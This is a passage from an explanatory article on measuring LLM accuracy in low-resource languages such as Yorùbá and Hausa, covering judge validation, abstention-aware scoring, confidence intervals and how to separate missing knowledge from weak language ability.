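- *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 95% agreement between a judge and one Swahili speaker on whether English and Swahili replies had similar meanings. The judge missed that *utoto*, "childishness", is harsher than the English "they're still learning".
- *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) covers a judge that marked problem passages in stories. In Hausa, its agreement with itself across repeated runs was 0.82 on a scale up to 1, but its agreement with human annotators was at most 0.46, even by the most lenient measure.
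- *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compares GPT-5.2 with native speakers as graders of language lessons in ten African languages. The native speakers usually gave higher scores, so judges aren't always too lenient.

The Hausa result shows why running the judge several times can't replace human grading. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) makes the same point about comparing a judge's verdicts across languages, since a judge can be consistently wrong. Many judges are also inconsistent across languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the best kappa for one judge's verdicts on the same content in different languages was 0.54.

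Researchers often skip human grading in low-resource languages, where they need it most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that use LLM judges in several languages or in low-resource ones. Twenty-three compare the judge's grades with human grades or known answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. Eight report no such check, and three of those eight use judges in low-resource languages, including Yorùbá. The survey also recommends using simpler measures alongside the judge, such as one based on shared strings of letters, which can reveal replies in the wrong language variety.

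Afolabi and colleagues left human grading for future work too. Their judge, Claude Opus 5, was also one of the eight models they tested. They told it to accept numbers that were "very close" to the reference answer, such as 89% for 88.9%, but set no limit on the difference. Since most of the answers are numbers, the judge needed little Yorùbá and its errors may well be few, but nobody has measured them.

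### Checking a judge against human grades

A good result in one language doesn't carry over to another. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends validating both the judge and its prompt separately for each language. For a Hausa test, this could work as follows:

1. Write the grading rules. They should cover inflected names, spelling, replies in other languages, rounding, false additions and abstentions.
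2. Select about 200 replies from all the models, half of which the judge marked right and half wrong. A purely random sample from a hard test would contain few right replies.
3. Have two native speakers grade the replies separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts or the models' names. If they often disagree, the rules are probably unclear. A third speaker can settle the remaining cases.
4. Count the replies that the judge wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected, for each model if there are enough.
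5. If the judge needs a new prompt, test it on fresh replies. A prompt adjusted to fit the first 200 will look better on them than it really is.

Suppose a test has 500 questions, and the judge marks 150 of a model's replies right (30%) and 350 wrong. Native speakers grade 100 from each group. They confirm 96 of the replies marked right and find that 6 of those marked wrong were right. The corrected score is 0.30 × 96% + 0.70 × 6%, or 33%. The judge agrees with the native speakers on about 95% of all replies, but its score is 3 points too low. The correction is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so a larger human sample would be worthwhile if the team needs a precise score.

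An automatic judge's errors distort a comparison between languages more when the error rate differs between them. If the judge rejects 2% of correct answers in English and 15% in Yorùbá, a model that is 40% accurate in both languages will appear about 5 percentage points less accurate in Yorùbá. For a small test, it may be simplest to have a native speaker grade the answers instead. Eight models answering 100 questions produce 800 short answers, which would take about four and a half hours to grade at 20 seconds each.

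### Counting abstentions

A model that declines to answer leaves the user uninformed, while one that gives a false answer misleads them. Chen and colleagues therefore divided MSQA replies into three groups, whose shares add up to 100%: correct (CO), not attempted (NA) and incorrect (IN). They calculated two more figures from these:

- Correct given attempted: CGA = CO/(CO + IN)
- Combined score: F = 2 × CO × CGA/(CO + CGA)

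Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 39.5% of the questions and abstained on 38.8%. It attempted the other 61.2%, so its CGA is 39.5/61.2, or 64.5%. Its combined score is 2 × 39.5 × 64.5/(39.5 + 64.5), or 49.0.

| Model | CO | NA | IN | CGA | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% | 64.5% | 49.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.8% | 3.8% | 56.3% | 41.4% | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.1% | 3.4% | 46.6% | 51.8% | 50.9 |

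The first two models look equally good on CO alone, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more than twice as many false answers. CGA leaves out declined questions, so a model could score 100% by answering one easy question correctly and declining the rest. NA includes vague replies as well as admissions of not knowing, so Claude's 38.8% may overstate how often it admitted not knowing.

The combined score depends on an unstated choice about how bad a false answer is compared with an abstention. With the figures written as fractions, it simplifies to F = 2CO/(2 − NA). A model that answers 39.5% of the questions correctly would score 39.5 if all its other answers were false and 56.6 if it abstained on the rest. GPT-5.4 ranks slightly above Claude Opus 4.7 on this measure despite giving many more false answers, which may be the wrong order for a medical assistant.

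A team can make the choice explicit by awarding one point for a right answer, none for an abstention and −*c* for a wrong answer. With *c* = 1, Claude scores 17.8, GPT-5.4 scores 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores −16.5. Answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% when *c* = 1. The team should tell the models the rule beforehand, since the instructions can change how often they guess.

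Abstentions can also distort comparisons between languages. Claude Opus 4.7's combined score was 68.9 in French but 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai, which Chen and colleagues interpret as uneven cultural knowledge. But the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 43.9 in Chinese and 51.0 in Thai. The new version seems more likely to have declined more questions in those languages than to have lost the ability to answer most of them. Abstention rates for each language would settle this.

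### Scoring long answers

Language models often answer in several paragraphs, and such an answer may be partly true. FActScore, a method developed for English in 2023, splits a long answer into individual claims and calculates the share that a source supports. "Born in Kano in 1950, she became a judge" contains three claims, so it scores 67% if only the year is wrong.

In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) extended this to nine languages, including Swahili and Bengali. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for biographies in each language and translated them into English with GPT-3.5. A small model, Mistral-7B, then split the translations into facts and checked each one against English Wikipedia. To test the translation step, they took English biographies that people had already graded and had GPT-4 translate them into the other languages. The automatic scores correlated with the human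 ones at 0.80 to 0.84 in every language. This is encouraging, but biographies that a model writes directly in Swahili may be harder to translate into English than ones that GPT-4 translated from English.

English Wikipedia lacks articles on many local politicians and musicians, so Shafayat and colleagues also tried using other language editions as the source. The error in the score was larger when the article was shorter. Combining several European editions brought the error close to zero, but this doesn't help when a person has an article in only one language and it is short.

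In *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, Vu, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) directly measured the effect of using sources that contain little information. Native speakers checked biographies written by GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, first against one Wikipedia page in the same language and then against the whole internet.

| Model and language | Facts supported by Wikipedia | Facts supported by the internet |
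|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish | 88.4% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 81.9% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4, Bengali | 61.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Pro, Spanish | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Gemini Pro, Arabic | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Gemini Pro, Bengali | 57.8% | 82.0% |

GPT-4 seems to be 27 points less accurate in Bengali than in Spanish when its answers are checked against Wikipedia, but the gap disappears when they are checked against the internet. The Bengali Wikipedia pages left out more than a third of the true claims. A Hausa biography checked only against Hausa Wikipedia would probably have the same problem. Scorers should therefore count claims that the source contradicts separately from claims it doesn't mention.

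Vu, Krumdick and colleagues scored only relevant biographies, so the high Bengali score doesn't reflect how often GPT-4 wrote irrelevant ones. In a larger set of 100, they labelled 29% of its Bengali biographies irrelevant, compared with 1% of its Spanish ones. In Spanish, it abstained on 27% instead. The share of supported facts also doesn't reflect how much a model writes. Two safe sentences can score higher than a far more useful full page, so reports should give the number of supported facts next to the percentage.

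Splitting the text into facts also causes errors. GPT-4 made 0.08 errors per sentence in Spanish and 0.14 in Bengali, while GPT-3.5 made 0.25 and 0.58. Both models left out details, repeated facts and added ones that weren't in the text. When GPT-4 checked the facts, it often relied on what it had learned in training instead of the page provided. This caused 73% of the disagreements between GPT-4 and native speakers that the researchers examined. Current models are much better, but local sources still have gaps, and the 2025 Urdu pipeline also had trouble finding evidence.

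### Small test sets

GPT-5.6 answered 28 of the 100 NaijaFacts questions correctly in English and 22 in Yorùbá. To check whether chance could explain such a difference, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) suggests treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the model's accuracy on the whole pool. For accuracy *p* on *n* questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 4.5 percentage points for English and 4.1 for Yorùbá.

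If the two scores came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.5² + 4.1²), or about 6 points. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, would run from −6 to +18 points, so the true difference could easily be zero.

The standard error formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. AfroLlama-V1 answered none of the 100 Igbo questions correctly, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's accuracy were known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval, which gives 0% to 3.7% here. In the paper's simulations of 100-question tests, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

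GPT-5.6 answered the same questions in both languages, however, so the samples aren't independent. Questions with the same result in both languages cancel out. If *b* questions were right only in English and *c* only in Yorùbá, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. The exact form of McNemar's test gives the probability that *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as *b* to *c*. Researchers usually call a difference significant if this probability, *p* in the last column, is below 0.05. All four rows below are consistent with scores of 28% and 22%.

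| Right only in English | Right only in Yorùbá | Right in both | Standard error of the difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 22 | 2.4 points | 0.03 |
| 10 | 4 | 18 | 3.7 points | 0.18 |
| 16 | 10 | 12 | 5.1 points | 0.33 |
| 22 | 16 | 6 | 6.1 points | 0.42 |

Only the first row is reasonably good evidence that the model is worse in Yorùbá. The last row is roughly what we would expect if the results in the two languages were unrelated, in which case pairing the questions doesn't help. The published averages don't show which row is closest to the truth, but anyone can find out by counting from the per-question results that Afolabi and colleagues release.

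Pairing can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 28% to 22%, a team would need about 810 questions per language with independent samples, but about 300 with paired questions if the results differed as often as in the second row. Uzor and colleagues used McNemar's test on 296 multiple-choice questions and found a significant drop from English to Igbo for all eight models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose drop was small. When a team compares many models and languages, a few differences will look significant by chance. Comparing eight models in English and each of four other languages takes 32 tests, and one or two would probably give p-values below 0.05 even if no real differences existed.

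Asking each question several times reduces the uncertainty in a model's score less than adding questions does. Chen and colleagues ran every model five times on MSQA's 1,064 questions, and a model's score typically varied by less than 1 point between runs. The choice of questions created more uncertainty, with an average margin of error of about 2.5 points. Treating the 5,320 replies as independent would give a margin of about 1.3 points, which is much too narrow.

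### Many questions from one source

The calculations so far assume that the questions are independent, but in NaijaFacts, 81 of the 100 questions about Nigeria come from one survey report. A model may get many of these 81 right or nearly all of them wrong, depending on whether it has learned the report's main tables.

The correlation *ρ* measures how much more alike the results are for questions from the same source than for questions from different sources. With *m* questions per source, it multiplies the variance of the score by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, called the design effect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that such calculations predicted the spread of real scores well as long as they took into account how the questions had been selected.

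Nobody has measured *ρ* for the Nigerian survey. If it is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 80 × 0.05 = 5, and the 81 questions carry as much information as about 16 independent ones (81/5). The whole set of 100 would be equivalent to about 23 independent questions, so the standard error of the 28% score would be about 9 points instead of 4.5.

The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation. At 0.02, the 81 questions would be worth about 31 independent questions, and at 0.10 only 9. Qiu found a typical value of 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project and 0.74 for maths problems that differed only in their names and numbers. Questions about one survey are probably closer to the programming tasks, but this is a guess. A team can't estimate the correlation from the 81 questions alone because they all come from one source. It would have to use an earlier test with several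 sources.

The reduction to 16 applies to conclusions about Nigerian statistics in general. A claim only about a model's accuracy on this report doesn't need the correction. The correction may also be smaller for the difference between English and Yorùbá. If a model hasn't learned the report at all, it gets the questions wrong in both languages, and those errors cancel out in the difference.

Translations of the same question form groups too. Miller's example is MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Treating them as 2,500 separate questions gives a standard error of 0.9 points for one model, while grouping the translations gives 1.6. An average over Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin needs the same correction, because it is based on 400 replies about only 100 facts. *evalci* (2026) describes free software for paired and grouped comparisons.

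A team writing a new test can avoid most of the problem by using more sources. With a correlation of 0.05, 100 questions are worth:

| Sources | Questions per source | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 20 | 5 | 83 |
| 5 | 20 | 51 |
| 1 | 100 | 17 |

To get as much information from five sources as from 100 questions spread over twenty, the team would have to write about 475 questions.

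## Telling missing knowledge from weak language ability

On average, the eight models tested in NaijaFacts correctly answered only 11% of the Yorùbá questions about Nigeria. Comparing this with their English score helps to separate missing facts from weak Yorùbá, but a low English score could also mean that such questions are hard whichever country they are about. Afolabi and colleagues therefore varied the country as well as the language.

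### Five languages and three countries

Each model answered 1,500 questions: the 100 about Nigeria and their British and American versions, all in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. An AI research assistant looked up the official British and American figures, and the native speakers who had written the questions checked them. Six of the models are large general-purpose ones, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The other two, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1, have 8 billion parameters and extra training in African languages. The averages over all eight were:

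| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Pidgin | 44.2% | 44.9% | 17.5% |
| Hausa | 35.1% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Igbo | 33.5% | 34.2% | 13.2% |
| Yorùbá | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

The facts are the same within each column, so the drop from English to Yorùbá estimates the effect of language. It is 9 points for Nigeria, 22 for the UK and 24 for the US. Comparing countries within the English row, the models score about 30 points lower on Nigeria than on the other two, which Afolabi and colleagues attribute to missing knowledge. In the Yorùbá row, this gap is only 16 points.

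The British and American columns differ by at most a point, although far more online text is about the US than about Britain. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that online prominence can't explain the Nigerian gap. That seems too strong, since Britain and the US may both have more than enough coverage.

### Points and proportions

Models score 50% on English questions about the UK and US. Switching to questions about Nigeria lowers accuracy by 30 points, and switching the language to Yorùbá lowers it by 23. Afolabi and colleagues say that the knowledge effect dominates because the 30-point gap between countries is more than three times the 9-point language effect, but that 9-point fall starts from 20%, where accuracy had much less room to fall.

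Dividing each average by the English score for the same country gives the accuracy in each language as a share of English accuracy. These ratios are calculated from the published averages and do not appear in the paper.

| Language | US | UK | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pidgin | 88% | 91% | 87% |
| Hausa | 70% | 72% | 75% |
| Igbo | 67% | 70% | 66% |
| Yorùbá | 53% | 56% | 56% |

Asking in Yorùbá instead of English lowers accuracy by more than twice as many percentage points on American facts as on Nigerian ones, but the proportional drop is about the same for both, a little under half of the English score. In every language tested, accuracy on facts about Nigeria is about 40% of accuracy on facts about the UK and US.

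This pattern is expected if a right answer depends separately on knowing the fact and being able to use the language. If *K* is the share of facts that models can give in English, and *L* is the share of those that they can still give in Yorùbá, accuracy in Yorùbá should be *K* × *L*. With *L* at 54%, a *K* of 50% gives 27%, and a *K* of 20% gives 11%, both close to the observed scores. Yorùbá questions about Nigeria have the lowest score in the table, but combining the two difficulties does not reduce accuracy beyond what *K* × *L* predicts.

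As a proportion of the score, the knowledge effect is still larger than the language effect, but no longer much larger. Switching to questions about Nigeria removes about 60% of the score, and switching to Yorùbá removes about 46%. Proportions are better for judging how well models handle Yorùbá, because they don't depend on how many facts the models had to begin with, but points are better for predicting what users would gain. If models lost no accuracy in Yorùbá, their accuracy on Nigerian statistics would rise from 11% to 20%. If they had Nigerian facts as often as British and American ones but remained as weak in Yorùbá, it would rise to 27%.

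These averages combine results from very different models. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 answered questions about the UK and US almost as well in the Nigerian languages as in English, with changes between −6 and +3 points. The three strongest models, including Grok 4.6, scored between 66% and 79% on these countries in English but only 28% or 29% on Nigeria. For GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, missing knowledge is a bigger problem than weak language ability.

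On questions about British and American facts, Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 scored 28 to 32 points lower in the Nigerian languages than in English, a loss of about two-thirds. That implies English scores of around 45% on these questions, compared with 18% and 17% on questions about Nigeria. For these two models, the language effect is about as large as the knowledge effect.

The two African-adapted models scored 11% and 15% on questions about Nigeria in English, and lost half of their accuracy in Yorùbá on average, the same share as the larger models. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that adapting a small model to Nigerian languages neither teaches it the facts nor protects it from the language effect. Comparing the two models with Llama 3 8B, which both are based on, would be fairer than comparing them with models 30 to 100 times their size. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the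 extra training helped a good deal but still left them behind the larger models.

### Whether the questions match

This reading of the table assumes that the questions are equally hard for all three countries. Changing the country name was not enough to adapt every question. For example, one asks what NPC stands for in Nigeria's statistical system (National Population Commission), and its British version needs a British institution. Five of the British answers come from legislation, while none of the Nigerian ones do.

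Accuracy varies greatly with the type of question. Across all languages, the models correctly answered 59.8% of the 11 questions about Nigeria's statistical system, but only 8.6% of the 81 questions based on the 2024 household survey. The 11 are also the only Nigerian questions whose answers aren't numbers. If the American set had ten more questions of the easier type, its score would rise by about 5 points. Such differences probably don't explain the whole 30-point gap, but they could explain some of it. The 81 survey questions also provide much less information than 81 independent questions would.

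Afolabi and colleagues also argue that the age of the statistics doesn't matter, because models scored about the same on questions about the 2006 census (9.2%) as on questions about the 2024 survey. Only three questions are about that census, so this is weak evidence.

### Answering in English

A model might understand a Yorùbá question and know the answer but be unable to express it in Yorùbá. To test this, Afolabi and colleagues repeated the Nigerian questions in the four Nigerian languages and asked for answers in English. Average accuracy rose by 0.5 points for Pidgin and 1.9 for Yorùbá, and fell by 0.9 for Hausa and 0.2 for Igbo. They conclude that a model that gets a Nigerian fact wrong in Yorùbá does not know the fact.

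The experiment shows that writing the answer is rarely the problem, which isn't surprising when most answers are numbers. But the questions were still in Yorùbá. When they were in English too, accuracy was 20% instead of 13%, so the models evidently had some facts they couldn't retrieve from a Yorùbá question. The experiment would have been more informative with the British and American questions, where accuracy could have risen by more than 20 points instead of 9.

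### Fifty-four African countries

To find out whether Nigeria is unusual, Afolabi and colleagues made 118 to 125 English questions for each African country and tested Claude Opus 5 on them. Software took the statistical answers directly from the databases of the World Bank and the household survey programme, so no model could introduce a wrong figure.

| Subject | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
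| Culture | 689 | 95.8% |
| Politics | 642 | 97.7% |
| Statistics | 5,358 | 26.0% |

Nigeria's overall score was 36.0%, a little below the average of 40.1%. Scores ranged from 28.8% for Chad to 58.4% for Morocco. With about 120 questions per country, many of the differences in between could be due to chance.

The culture and politics questions cover prominent facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks. A test made only of these would suggest that the model has almost nothing left to learn about Africa. Its answers to the statistics questions suggest that it has a lot left to learn, but few people outside statistical offices know those figures either.

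Models also struggle with numerical questions about places outside Africa. Afolabi and colleagues cite a test on American counties in which models scored 56.8% on narrative questions and below 15.5% on numerical ones. The 54-country set has no British or American counterpart, so it can't be used to measure how much of the difficulty is specific to Africa. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that the figures are hard to learn because they appear mainly in tables inside PDF reports, while training data consists mostly of prose. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

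### Everyday culture

*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) concluded the opposite, that weak language ability is the main limitation. Each of its questions is about a photograph and exists in both English and an African language. The prompts told the models which country the photograph was from. To check language ability, the researchers also used AfriMMLU, a test of general knowledge, and AfriXNLI, in which models decide whether one sentence implies another.

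| Model | Culture, English | Culture, African languages | AfriMMLU, English | AfriMMLU, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7% | 76.3% | 94.0% | 83.5% |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 55.2% | 41.5% | 62.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | 49.8% | 31.3% | 73.8% | 36.1% |

Tonja and colleagues compare a "language understanding gap" of 13 to 47 points on the check tasks with a "cultural knowledge gap" of 2 to 19 points on the culture questions. Both gaps are differences between English and African-language scores, so the second measures the effect of language on culture questions, not missing knowledge. Measuring missing knowledge would require equally hard questions about other places, as in NaijaFacts. Tonja and colleagues add that models also struggle with the culture questions in English, so missing knowledge and weak language ability both contribute.

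Afolabi and colleagues explain the disagreement by subject. They think that models largely know everyday culture, so errors there come mainly from weak language ability, whereas models don't know official statistics in any language. The results on open questions are evidence against this. Without answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 38% of the culture questions correctly in English, and the smaller models answered between 9% and 24%. Guessing doesn't explain why Gemini did better on multiple-choice questions, since its score there is still 72% after correcting for guessing. Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than producing it, and some errors may come from misreading the photograph or from a judge that rejected a valid alternative, but a score of 38% is still hard to reconcile with the claim that the model knows most of the culture in question.

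The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. In both, the strongest models lose little accuracy in African languages, and most of the questions they get wrong in those languages they also get wrong in English. Weaker models lose much more accuracy. Qwen scores 31.3% in African languages, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The studies also tested models of different strength, since Tonja and colleagues used mostly small open models from 2025.

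*Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also tests knowledge of everyday culture. It adapts short questions from BLEnD, such as the age at which children start preschool, and varies both the country and the language. The eight models, from 2024 or earlier, scored on average 8.8 points higher on questions about China in Chinese than in English, and 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesia in Indonesian. The language effect can thus be negative, meaning that models do better in the local language, as they often did on the local questions in *MultiLoKo*. Some of this advantage may come from grading, since an English reply may not match the translated name of a local snack. On questions about Iran, the models scored about a point lower in Persian than in English, partly because Bloomz had little or no training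 in Persian.

The country effect also depended on the model. In Spanish, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.0 on questions about Spain and 82.0 on questions about the US, while Llama 3 8B scored 58.9 and 74.5. Strong models seem to have closed most of the gap for everyday life in Spain, but this is little evidence that they have done the same for northern Nigeria.

### The same facts in many languages

Four further studies asked the same facts in several languages, mostly with older models and languages that have more text than Yorùbá.

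*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models from 2023 and 2024 on about 800 questions in 13 languages, including Nepali and Swahili. Each question asks which country a city, artist, festival or similar item belongs to. The best model, Llama 3 70B, was wrong on 2.4% of questions asked in the language of the country concerned and 9.9% of those asked in other languages. For Llama 3 8B, the error rates were 4.6% and 25.8%.

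The design probably exaggerates this local advantage. When a Nepali question is about something Nepalese, the right answer is always Nepal. A model that answered "Nepal" to every Nepali question would get all of these right and all the others wrong. Counting how often models wrongly name the language's own country would show how large this effect is. Some errors also come from names written in another script. In Hindi, for example, Llama 3 70B mistook the French city of Dijon for Rio de Janeiro.

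Models often retrieve even local facts more easily in English than in the local language. In *Better To Ask in English?*, Rohera, Ginimav and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 200 questions, most of them about India, in English and 19 Indian languages. An LLM judge scored factual accuracy from 1 to 5. Gemma 2 9B scored 3.69 in English, 3.45 in Hindi and 1.66 in Manipuri. GPT-4o correctly named the editor of *Darpan*, the first Marathi newspaper, when asked in English, but named someone else when asked in Marathi.

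Rohera and colleagues say that models score higher in English than in every Indian language on every measure, but GPT-4o scored slightly higher in Hindi (4.32) than in English (4.24). Each of the three smaller models also has the same published scores in Odia as in Urdu on all six measures. This is almost certainly a copying error, so any comparison should leave out at least one of these two languages.

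*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tests models on facts about nine countries in seven languages, none of them low-resource. Its multiple-choice questions cover 1,760 monuments, national parks, leaders and wars. Most of the eight main models date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 placed 97% of the national parks correctly in English, 83% in Hindi and 60% in Chinese. Yet models often did better on India, China and Japan than on Germany or Spain, so a model's knowledge of a country doesn't necessarily match its skill in that country's language. However, each country has its own monuments and wars, so the questions may be easier for some countries than for others.

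Their results show two ways in which multiple-choice tests can mislead. Llama 2 7B scored 3.8% on monuments in Hindi, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It must often have failed to give a recognisable choice, so the score is a poor measure of its knowledge of monuments. When the same question is asked in seven languages, a model that guesses among four options has an 87% chance of getting it right at least once, so a correct answer in only one language is poor evidence that the model has learned the fact.

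*Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested the newest models in these four studies, using 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian. The eight models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025. An LLM judge graded the answers for accuracy, fluency and completeness. The average combined score was 90.7% in English, 76.9% in Kazakh and 74.0% in Mongolian. Accuracy alone was 78.5%, 65.5% and 62.7%, respectively.

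Aya Expanse alone causes more than half of the gap in the combined score. It fell from 82.3% in English to 15.7% in Kazakh and 4.7% in Mongolian. Its Kazakh answers often failed because they were in Kyrgyz, a related language. Without this model, the average loss is about 6 points in Kazakh instead of 14, and 8 in Mongolian instead of 17. For the five models that Beibitkhan calls English-first, which include the three named above, the losses are 4 points in Kazakh and 5 in Mongolian. This fits the NaijaFacts results, in which language had a small effect on the strongest models and a large effect on the weaker ones.

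### Facts that a model has but can't recall

A model may have stored a fact even if it answers wrongly in every language. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from English Wikipedia to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the answer and had it complete the sentence, or replaced the last sentence with a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two about each of the two names or values that the fact connects.

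GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Frontier models failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts when they answered without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited, but without reasoning it could recall only 63.3% of the facts it had stored from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most visited.

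Afolabi and colleagues' "knowledge effect" could therefore include facts that the models have stored but can't recall. Their experiment with English answers can't show whether it does, because it changed only the language of the reply. A better test would give the model a paragraph from the Nigerian survey report, cut off just before the figure. A correct answer would be good evidence that the model has stored the figure, provided that the paragraph doesn't make it easy to guess. Wikipedia prose is probably much easier to memorise than tables in a PDF, so the share of Nigerian statistics that the models have stored may be far below 95%.

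### Reading very low scores

If a model gets 2% of the English questions right, its score can't drop by more than 2 points in Yorùbá, even if it can't read the language at all. A small difference between two very low scores is therefore no evidence that the model understands Yorùbá well.

Proportions don't solve this, because they become very uncertain. Mistral Large 3 answered 17 of the 100 Nigerian questions correctly in English and 2 in Yorùbá, so a few lucky guesses would greatly change the proportion. Its true accuracy in Yorùbá could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 7%. Even if its English accuracy were exactly 17%, its Yorùbá accuracy could be anywhere from 3% to 41% of that.

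To measure the language effect, a team should add questions that the model can answer in English, such as the NaijaFacts questions about the UK and US. If the model fails on these in Yorùbá, its Yorùbá is weak or the translation is bad. If it does well on them but badly on questions about Nigeria in both languages, the main problem is missing facts, failed recall or wrong reference answers rather than the Yorùbá.

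### What a developer should do

A developer can look at the pattern of answers to individual questions and choose the next step accordingly.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English, wrong in Hausa | weak Hausa or a bad translation | a native speaker reads the question | more Hausa training text |
| Sometimes right in Hausa | unstable answers | ask the question several times | combine several answers |
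| Wrong in both, but completes the source sentence | failed recall | allow reasoning before the answer | reasoning, or training in using stored facts |
| Wrong in both, and can't complete the sentence | missing fact | confirm the reference answer | training on local sources, or search |

Combining a model's answers is easy to try because it requires no training. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the language effect arises because a model's answers vary more in the target language. Combining responses raised their measure of transfer between languages by up to 12 points. This can help only if the model produces the right answer reasonably often, so it won't help when the model consistently gives the same wrong year.

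Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering helped reasoning models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Reasoning takes more time and computing power, however, and nobody has yet repeated this experiment in Hausa or Yorùbá, where a model may also reason less well.

Another option is to have the model translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. In Beibitkhan's test, this raised the combined scores of Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 by about 2 points in Kazakh and 4 in Mongolian, but slightly lowered those of the English-first models. With 50 questions, such small changes could be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues found that translation can also make local questions harder, so a developer should test this method separately on local and general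 questions.

If only its Yorùbá improved, the average model would still answer about 80% of the questions on Nigerian statistics incorrectly. Letting it look up official tables, as Afolabi and colleagues suggest, seems the most promising remedy and would also keep the figures up to date without retraining. The model would still need enough Yorùbá to work out which figure the user wants.
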